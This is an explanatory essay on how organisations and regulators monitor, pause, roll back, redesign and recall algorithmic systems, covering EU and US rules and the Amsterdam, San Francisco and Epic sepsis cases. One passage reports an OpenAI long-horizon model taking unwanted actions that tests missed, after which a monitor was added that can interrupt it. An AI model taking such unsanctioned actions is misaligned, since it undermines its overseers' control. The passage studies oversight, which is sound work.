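Thresholds cannot cover unforeseen harms, so someone must also be free to act when no threshold applies. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's factories, where any worker could pull a cord to stop the production line. Amazon gave its customer service staff a similar power to take defective products off sale. The tax department might let any inspector halt an investigation for a day, which would do little damage if the inspector was wrong.

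### Redesign, and why it needs new tests

Restrictions limit the damage a fault causes but don't fix the fault. Redesign means changing the model, the requirements or the procedure around them, and then testing the system again.

The most obvious thing to change is the model. Johnson and colleagues mention a program by Epic, an American health software company, that predicts sepsis. After independent investigations found flaws in it, Epic released a second version that used completely different inputs, predicted a different outcome, and was meant to be trained on each hospital's own data. A new model makes new mistakes, so if the tax department removes a proxy for ethnicity, it may close the gap between ethnic groups but open one between age groups. The department also needs fresh declarations to test the new model, because it used the old ones to find and fix the fault.

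Language models need even more testing. Microsoft points out in its advice on incident response that the same prompt may produce a harmful answer today and a different one tomorrow. If a fault appears in one answer out of 100, a single trial will look fine 99% of the time. The team would have to run the prompt about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Sometimes the model does what the designers asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. The department might learn that investigations of one group last three times as long as those of other groups, and add a requirement that they take equally long. The algorithm's earlier test results can't show whether it meets this requirement, because nobody measured the length of investigations. The new requirement may also conflict with an old one, since inspectors who have to finish sooner may accuse more honest people.

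The department can also change the procedure without changing the model or the requirements, for instance by making inspectors write down a reason before they open an investigation. Inspectors who are short of time may paste in the same sentence every time. Tests on stored data cannot reveal this, because it depends on how inspectors react to the procedure. The department would have to try the new procedure in one district and compare the results with those elsewhere.

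Many owners tried to repair an algorithm before they gave it up, but redesign doesn't answer every objection. Some of the campaigners Johnson and colleagues studied objected to a system existing at all, such as facial recognition by the police, and a more accurate version would not have satisfied them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company restricted and redesigned a model built to work alone for long periods. At first, only OpenAI's staff could use the model. It took unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught, and the company paused access. OpenAI then made new tests from the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the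 company judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend this order, but the evidence that it worked is weak. OpenAI evaluated its own repair, replayed only a small set of cases and gave no detection rate. It said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since then, but that period was only several weeks. The pause was also unusually easy because no outside customers depended on the model.

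### What rollback cannot undo

Reversibility is one of van de Poel's meta-values, but he applies it only to how a system develops, not to everything the system causes. Although storing old versions costs little, even this limited demand is hard to meet.

An old version of a system may no longer work well if conditions have changed since it was last used. OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o within about a day because the faulty update was only a few days old. But last year's tax algorithm predates this year's exemptions, so nobody knows how it would treat the people who claim them. The tax department would have to test it again before relying on it.

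Other systems may also depend on the new version. Suppose the old algorithm graded declarations from 1 to 5 and the new one scores them from 0 to 100. If the debt collection office has built its software around the new scores, a rollback will break that software. Johnson and colleagues call this a domino effect. They found that organisations could abandon a chatbot much more easily than an algorithm embedded in a bureaucracy. When American courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials had to rush to develop a new way to assess it. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about Galactica, a language model that Meta withdrew because it produced fabricated information. Hardly anyone had come to depend on it, since it had been available for only three days.

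A faulty version can also leave errors in the data. The imaginary tax algorithm uses earlier suspicion of fraud as an input, so a wrong flag this year may raise an honest person's score next year, whichever version is running. The department has to correct those records as well as restore the software.

The longer a version is in use, the harder it tends to be to go back to the old one. The department could measure this difficulty with a drill every few months, running the old version on current declarations and noting how long the switch takes and what breaks. The chipmaker NVIDIA also recommends regular drills in its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

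### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer. O'Brien and colleagues exclude these models from their plan because the restrictions they discuss would be "largely unenforceable". The developer can remove the files from its own website, warn people and offer a better version, but it can't delete other people's copies or make them install the update. It couldn't retrieve every copy even if it were legally ordered to recall the model.

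Published weights make a system more reversible for each deployer, but less reversible for the developer and for society. If the tax department runs its chatbot on a model it has downloaded, no supplier can take the old version away, so the department can always go back to it.

If reversibility were an absolute constraint on developers, as van de Poel's wording suggests, they could never publish weights. That seems too strict for a small model that sorts letters, because the worst likely harm is modest and the deployer's independence is worth having. The constraint is much more reasonable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Any developer that publishes weights has to do more of its testing before release, because it will have fewer ways to correct a mistake afterwards.

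### Putting past decisions right

Stopping a harmful system protects people from its future decisions but does not help those it has already harmed. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an organisation abandoned an algorithm after using it, the organisation did not reconsider past decisions. As far as they could tell, employers did not look again at CVs an algorithm had rejected, and officials did not reopen child welfare cases closed with an algorithm's help. The study relied on public sources, so it may have missed some private settlements.

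To correct past decisions, an organisation first has to find the people affected. It needs logs of which version of the system made each decision, going back to when the fault began, which may be long before anyone noticed it. It should contact those people itself, because many won't know an algorithm was involved, and an application form would mostly help people confident enough to apply. It also has to halt any penalties still in force and reopen appeals whose deadlines have passed.

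Even with good logs, the department may not be able to tell exactly whom the bias harmed. Suppose the tax algorithm flagged 1,400 of one group's honest taxpayers and would have flagged 1,000 without the bias. The bias added about 400 wrongful investigations, but the department can't be sure which ones. Running the corrected algorithm on the old declarations would give only a rough answer, because it also makes mistakes. It is probably fairest to offer all 1,400 the same remedy.

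Someone then has to decide each case again without relying on the faulty result. In 2020, British exam boards withdrew the A-level grades that an algorithm had assigned and replaced them with grades based on teachers' assessments. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) studied how this affected people in Bangladesh, where students also take these exams. They argue that removing an algorithm does not necessarily undo its consequences. One participant told them that the algorithm's ghost had "lived on in the revised output". At the tax department, an inspector who reopens a file may be swayed by the old score at the top, so the department should hide it.

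Correcting a decision may not repay the money someone lost because of it. Johnson and colleagues found only a few owners who paid for the damage. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. In Arkansas, three people whose home care an algorithm had severely cut received $460,000 in a court settlement, while hundreds of others similarly affected received nothing. No owner in the study compensated people for non-material harm, such as distress.

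Arkansas paid the whole settlement, although an outside supplier had developed the algorithm. Johnson and colleagues argue that suppliers should be liable too, because otherwise they can keep selling the same product elsewhere with little consequence. Before launch, a deployer and its supplier can agree in their contract who will pay for reviews and compensation.

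## Who must monitor by law, and who can order a stop?

A contract between a developer and a deployer binds only them, and they could agree to check their system rarely and never stop it. Legislators can impose duties on both. The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties. They cover uses the Act classes as "high-risk", such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare benefits, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Most of these duties will not apply until December 2027 or later.

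They probably don't apply to the imaginary tax department. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, software for tax authorities' administrative proceedings does not count as high-risk law-enforcement AI, and no other entry on the list mentions tax. Another invented case does involve a use on the list. A city's welfare office buys a program that recommends whose benefits to reduce or stop. The Act calls a developer a "provider".

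### One high-risk system from launch to recall

The program must automatically log events for as long as it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 26*, a page of its online edition of the Act, requires the welfare office to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the program's purpose, and for at least six months. An office that keeps them for only six months may delete evidence that people still need. A claimant who loses her benefit in January might not win her appeal until the following year, when nobody could check what the program had recommended.

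The developer has to monitor too. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires it to collect and analyse data on the program's performance "actively and systematically" throughout the program's lifetime, following a written plan. This is close to what Umbrello and van de Poel ask for, but narrower, because the purpose is to check that the program still meets the Act's requirements, which cover matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The developer doesn't have to measure values that the requirements leave out, such as courtesy to claimants. It depends on the welfare office for much of its data, and the office has to pass on information only "where relevant".

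The office itself must monitor the program using the developer's instructions. If it has reason to think that the program may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use without waiting for an order.

This is the Act's strongest rule for stopping a system in use, but it sets no numerical threshold, so it will work best if the office sets its own before launch.

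Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a developer that has reason to think its program breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes copies already in use out of service.

Some harms also require a report to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these final deadlines, which run from the day the developer or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

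| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer has to report sooner if it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or finds one reasonably likely. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authorities have seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

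The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. The deadlines suit a death or a power cut better than bias, because a gap between ethnic groups emerges over months and no single case proves it. A developer could claim it became "aware" only when its statisticians had finished checking, perhaps a year after the first alarm. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by August 2025, but its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) shows it was still asking for comments on a draft in late September.

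### What the authorities can order

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities, which check whether products are safe and lawful. If an authority has good reason to think an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. If it finds a breach, it orders the company or public body responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company or public body doesn't take adequate action, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its country.

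The authority can also demand changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people, a failure that a value hierarchy cannot rule out.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has this power over some systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the office supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms, such as Grok in X.

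The AI Office can inspect premises, question staff, copy records, demand access to a system and order a company to keep its data. If a company will not cooperate, the Office can impose penalties for each day of delay. It can also close a case by making a company's promises binding, and reopen it if the company breaks them. It must publish these decisions, so outsiders can see what a company promised and look for signs of a breach.

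The Act lets equality bodies and other public defenders of fundamental rights obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority, but it does not let them stop the system.

### When does a redesign need a new assessment?

Before launch, the developer of a high-risk system must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed, or if the developer did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance. A learning system may change without a new assessment as long as the developer described the changes in advance. The examples below are invented.

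| Change to the welfare program | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Yearly retraining, within limits set out at launch | No |
| Removal of a proxy for ethnicity, with unplanned effects on accuracy | Probably |
| Use of the program to rank applicants for public housing | Yes |
| Larger print on the caseworker's screen | No |

If the welfare office makes a substantial modification itself, it takes on the developer's duties.

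The Omnibus notes that, among the uses on the high-risk list, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may currently need an outside body to assess them. The welfare program's developer would therefore carry out the new assessment of its redesign itself, and someone outside the company would look at the results only if an authority asked for them.

### The two-year delay

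The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council explain that they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The delay covers logging, the developer's duty to correct or recall a system, and the deployer's duty to monitor it and suspend its use.

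The start date for the developer's own monitoring and incident reports is less clear, because the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing these rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, from an annotated copy of the Act, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* concludes that the Omnibus brought monitoring and reporting forward for AI in some regulated products.

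However, the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, along with the requirements that developers must check their systems against. Because developers can hardly check continued compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, the monitoring duties will probably have little effect before December 2027, although a court could disagree.

The Omnibus also weakened the rules for the monitoring plan. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for every developer's plan. Now it only has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The Commission says this gives businesses more flexibility.

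A monitoring plan for a welfare program should differ from one for X-ray software, but both could have been required to include a few things, such as error rates for each affected group. Without such a requirement, a developer can measure average accuracy once a year and argue that this is proportionate.

The exemption for older systems is a bigger problem. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a developer has lawfully sold one copy by then, it can keep selling others of the same type under the exemption. Developers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, so the exemption would protect the welfare program for less than three years. But a bank could keep using an old credit-scoring program indefinitely without complying.

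This rule discourages redesign, which value sensitive design encourages. If the bank's supplier finds that the program is unfair and significantly changes it, the supplier takes on all the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but if it leaves the program alone, it takes on none. Legislators could have avoided the problem by giving private companies a final date as well.

Earlier, only developers of high-risk systems could rely on the Act to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary, which should also help with monitoring. Even the tax department might now be able to compare its error rates between ethnic groups. But it would have to delete the data once it had corrected the bias, which could make it harder to check a year later whether the correction had lasted.

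### General-purpose models

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2026. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

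The Commission used its new powers almost immediately, sending questions about safety, security and training to more than 30 companies in August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, describes this as its first regulatory move under the Act. AI models from several companies had recently been involved in hacking incidents. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that such requests come before a possible formal investigation. They are a much weaker step than a recall, but the answers could show whether companies monitor their models as they claim to.

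The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff members work on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. They now have to cover dozens of developers, including some of the world's richest companies.

### American federal agencies

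The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the White House sets rules for the government's own use of AI. The current rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An American tax algorithm could well qualify, because the definition depends on a decision's effect and not on a list of sectors. The memorandum excludes national security systems.

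An agency must test a high-impact system before use, assess its likely effects, train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight. It must then keep monitoring the system for harm to performance, security and people's rights, including harm caused by changes in the data or the setting. It also needs a plan for suspending the system until any inadequate performance is fixed. If the agency cannot reduce the risk enough, it must stop using the system. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place.

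The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The agency therefore monitors its own system, judges the results and can exempt itself from requirements. OMB can ask questions, but it is not an independent regulator, and it and the agencies work for the same president.

Evidence of compliance is limited, partly because it comes mainly from the agencies themselves, which must publish compliance plans and yearly lists of their AI uses. A plan shows what an agency intends to do, and a list may show that it claims to monitor a system, but neither proves that monitoring has ever found a fault or stopped a system. Agencies also obtained deadline extensions for many sensitive uses under the previous administration's similar memorandum.

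### Approving some redesigns in advance

Medical devices are under stricter control. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. This would be slow for software that a manufacturer wants to retrain several times a year, so in 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which allows specified changes without a new application.

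In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung tumours on scans. Its plan might allow it to sell a version retrained on images from new scanners only if that version finds at least 92% of tumours and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy patients in a fixed set of tests. A version for children would need a separate application, because the plan covers only adults.

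The AI Act has a similar exception for changes described in advance, but under it the welfare program's developer would set and assess its own limits, whereas the FDA reviews the limits itself. The American plans therefore come closer to what van de Poel wants from meta-values, since an outside body approves how a system may change before it changes. But they work only for changes that somebody can foresee, so if a hospital discovers a new kind of harm, the remedy will probably not be in the plan.

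A plan also does not ensure that anyone notices the harm. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a gradual loss of accuracy may not produce an injury that anyone connects to the software. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public which measures companies and hospitals rely on to evaluate AI devices in real use, how they detect drift and what result should trigger a response. This request for comments did not create any new duty to monitor.

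If a medical device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm, the FDA can order everyone to stop using it and then require a recall. Most recalls are voluntary, but a company that knows the FDA could force a recall has a good reason to start one itself.

### What can affected people do?

Suppose the welfare program recommends ending a disabled man's benefit, and a caseworker agrees. Once the high-risk rules apply, the office must tell him that it uses the program, and he can demand a clear explanation of the program's role and the main reasons for the decision. The law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that other EU or national laws can restrict the right to an explanation.

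He can also complain to the market surveillance authority. Steptoe notes that complainants do not need to show a special legal interest, so a charity could complain too. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 85*, the authority only has to take complaints "into account" in its work. The Act sets no deadline for an answer and does not entitle him to an investigation.

Complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises go through the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says these complaints cannot be anonymous, which may deter someone with an embarrassing story. The formal channel for complaints that a model's developer has broken the rules for general-purpose models is open only to companies that build systems on such a model (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*,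 2026). The woman who says her former partner used ChatGPT to write false reports about her could not use it.

Steptoe also observes that the AI Act gives people fewer rights than other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, people can usually demand that a human review a significant decision made about them entirely by a machine. A data protection authority can ban an organisation from processing personal data, and if the authority ignores a complaint for three months, the complainant can go to court. In 2023 the Italian authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month, until OpenAI made changes.

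The AI Act requires employers to tell staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but it does not require them to ask for staff's views. Countries may go further, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which the staff elect, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. This is one of the few arrangements that let affected people delay a system without first persuading a regulator.

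In the United States, M-25-21 directs agencies to offer people human review and a chance to appeal AI-assisted decisions where appropriate, and to seek feedback from users and the public. It is an instruction to agencies, and citizens generally can't enforce it in court. Patients can report a faulty device to the FDA or petition it to act, but the FDA decides whether to order a recall.

| Rules | Who monitors | Who can order a stop | What affected people can do |
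|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer and deployer | National authority or AI Office; the deployer must also suspend use itself | Demand an explanation, complain |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer, for the most advanced models | European Commission, through requests backed by fines | No formal complaint channel |
| M-25-21 | Federal agency | The agency itself | Appeal, give feedback |
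| FDA device rules | Manufacturer | FDA | Report harm, petition |

Courts can also stop a system under more general laws. In 2020, after campaign groups and two individuals sued, a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. Such cases take years and require lawyers, and claimants need evidence that the operator usually holds.

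None of these laws meets van de Poel's condition that the people exposed to a technology can influence how it is monitored and stopped. The AI Act's closest provision requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The welfare office would have to state who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer and what it will do if the harm occurs, but it could do this without talking to any claimants.

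Legislators could let affected people force a review of a system without letting any one person stop it. The Omnibus already gives national authorities a similar power. If one of them asks the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, the office has four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it will not. If a group of claimants had the same right, perhaps once their complaints had passed a statistical threshold, an authority would have to answer them but would still make the final decision.

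## What happened when public services and hospitals checked their systems?

San Francisco's school district, the city of Amsterdam and several American hospital groups each checked a system and found that it did not do what its designers intended. They differed in what they measured, who noticed the problem and how long it affected people.

### San Francisco's school assignments

San Francisco's neighbourhoods are heavily segregated, so its schools are too when children attend the nearest one. In 2011 the school district adopted an algorithm that let families apply to any school in the city. The district wanted to reduce racial isolation, give children equitable access to opportunities, and be transparent at every stage.

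Each family ranks as many schools as it likes. Elementary schools give priority first to siblings of current pupils, then to children from areas where schools have the lowest test scores. A random draw breaks ties. The program, a variant of a method called Top Trading Cycles, links each child to the school the family ranks highest, and each school to the child with the highest priority there. If Ana and Ben each have top priority at the school the other wants, the links form a loop and the two children swap. The program then repeats the process with the remaining children. Economists can prove that families gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, so parents with time to devise tactics should have no advantage.

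In December 2018 the city's Board of Education concluded that segregation had increased since the algorithm was introduced, and that many parents were unhappy. Many schools were now more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them. The board voted to stop using the algorithm and design a new system.

Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, used VSD to work out what had gone wrong. They did the study after the vote, so it explains the failure but did not uncover it. For the conceptual investigation, they read the district's policies and the economic research behind the algorithm, and grouped the district's goals into four values. For the empirical investigation, they interviewed 13 parents by phone, analysed 128 Reddit posts by 83 people, and examined the applications of 4,594 children due to start kindergarten in 2017. A journalist had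 obtained the applications through a public records request.

They found that the case for the algorithm rested on assumptions about families that were often false.

| Value | What the designers assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and predictability | Families will understand the algorithm, accept its results and rank schools honestly | No parent interviewed felt they clearly understood it, and some parents tried to game it |
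| Equity and diversity | All families can take part equally | Lack of time, money, transport or English limited some families' choices |
| Good schools | Competition for applicants will improve weak schools | Parents relied on reputation and stereotypes, and unpopular schools lacked the resources to attract them |
| Community | Schools have room for siblings and local children | Some popular schools were too small for their own neighbourhoods |

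The assignment system uses a random draw only to break ties, but people call it "the lottery", and one parent said it "could be bingo in the background for all I know". The designers could explain the procedure exactly, so they assumed that parents would find it transparent.

In 2017, 96% of children from the areas with the weakest schools got their first choice, compared with 58% of other children. By the measure that the algorithm optimises, the priority rule worked very well. But these children enrolled in schools where, on average, 45% of third-graders met the state's standard in English, compared with 57% at the schools other children attended. The priority did help, since the figure for their neighbourhood schools was only 32%, but it could not help families apply to schools they had no way of reaching. One parent, who had no car and a child with special needs, said a counsellor had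 suggested a school three blocks uphill.

The algorithm satisfies families' preferences, which in San Francisco were already divided by race and income, so it produced divided schools. The district would have missed this problem if it had monitored only how many families got their first choice.

Some of the evidence is weaker. Families with the priority ranked 5.5 schools on average and other families 11.6. This may be because better-off parents were using tactics or because, as Robertson and colleagues acknowledge, a family that is almost certain to get its first choice has little reason to write a long list. All 12 parents who gave details of their background lived in a household where someone had a university degree, and none of them was Black, so the interviews provide the least evidence about the families the policy was meant to help. The evidence on segregation only compares levels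 before and after. The district had used other systems of school choice for decades, and changes in who lived in the city could have contributed to the rise.

Replacing the algorithm was harder than rejecting it. Parents near popular schools wanted guaranteed local places, but in 2013–14 more than half of kindergarten applicants did not list their local school. A new system had to favour one of these groups, which is a political decision. In 2021 Robertson and colleagues still described the algorithm as the district's current system and the redesign as ongoing, so children were still getting places through a system that the board had judged a failure.

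### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to find such problems before they could affect many people. In 2019 its welfare department began to design Smart Check, an algorithm that would select benefit applications for investigation, much like the imaginary tax office's. Caseworkers were then selecting applications by hand, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. During an investigation, officials can demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced, and benefit payments may arrive late.

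MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project together. Their article, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), says the city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them that found real errors, and no bias. Officials hoped to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

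The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and whether they had claimed benefits before. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

For its main indicator of bias, the city chose the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The reporters' account of their methods, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, shows how much depends on this choice. These are four measures of the first version:

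| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse under the last measure. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged under the city's measure, and 70% more likely under the false-positive rate, which counts only people who needed no investigation. The false-positive rate seems closer to what a wrongly suspected person would complain about.

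The first version also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave those from non-Western applicants less weight and those from Western applicants more, and they did the reverse among the rest. The model then wrongly flagged the two groups almost equally often. The correction did not reduce the bias against men, and it widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not tested for bias against parents.

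#### The people who said no

The city had consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. In the autumn of 2021, officials first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients and includes some of them. The members persuaded officials to use fewer variables and to drop age, but they still opposed the plan. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. They argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

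This was an objection to the purpose of the system. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, thought the council would never have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. They had some reason to, since a national algorithm had helped officials wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government had resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Slimme Check* (2024) mentions the council's "valuable input" on the algorithm. That is accurate but incomplete, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the council supported the project.

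#### The live pilot

The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023. It ran from April to July according to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a government website, but between June and August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time an investigation could have consequences for the applicant.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing them. Its training data was probably part of the reason. More than half of the past cases it was trained on had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on such cases greatly overestimates how likely applicants are to need investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone.

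The bias was harder to explain, because it had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. But the reversal may be less clear than these results suggest. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, chance alone would produce a gap between the sexes at least that large nearly one time in five. The gap would be statistically significant by the usual test only if the model had wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants.

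De Koning and others wanted about a year more to test and refine the model. More data would have helped them tell bias from chance, but they would have had to collect it from people who could refuse to take part only by giving up their claim to benefits. De Koning admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. It seems right that an operator who can send investigators to poor people's homes should have to show that its system is fair, and by that standard the city had reason enough to stop.

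In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Caseworkers now select applications again, although the city's own test found them biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. The city has promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by 2025. It also could not properly compare the caseworkers with the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check during the pilot, so nobody could measure both on the same applications, but Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing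 each application alongside the model.

The reporters knew this much because the city was unusually open. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, it handed over everything they asked for at once. Privacy law barred it from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests and sent back totals. When they reran parts of their own earlier analysis, the figures did not match exactly, but the reporters saw no sign of manipulation and the main results stayed the same.

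### Epic's sepsis warning

Doctors have to treat sepsis quickly, so hospitals want a warning before the symptoms are obvious. In 2018 Epic, whose software holds many American hospitals' patient records, released a model to give that warning, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score every 15 minutes, and a high score can trigger an alert.

Epic reported in its fact sheet that the model's accuracy was between 76% and 83%. This measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance.

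In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients who had stayed in the university's hospitals 38,455 times. The model's AUROC was 63%, well below the claimed figure, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reported. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and about seven in eight of these alerts were false. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics, so it added little to what doctors were already doing.

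Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it relied on billing codes, which hospitals use to charge for treatment. In his view, these codes don't show precisely when a patient became ill.

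Later research suggested a more basic fault, that the model relied on doctors' existing suspicions. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. It could therefore appear accurate on old records without being useful as an early warning. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

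#### The second version

Epic released the second version in November 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) say in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the second version addressed earlier criticisms of the method. The 2021 study may have prompted the revision, though the timing alone does not prove it.

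Three evaluations appeared in 2026. The table sets their results per hospital visit beside those of 2021.

| Evaluation | Version | Visits | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | False alerts for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 38,455 | 63% | 33% | 7 |
| Four hospital groups | 2 | 227,091 | 82–92% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 3–7 |
| Mass General Brigham | 2 | 198,494 | 89% | 82% | 8 |
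| Tufts Medicine | 2 | 31,951 | 86% | 62% | 6 |

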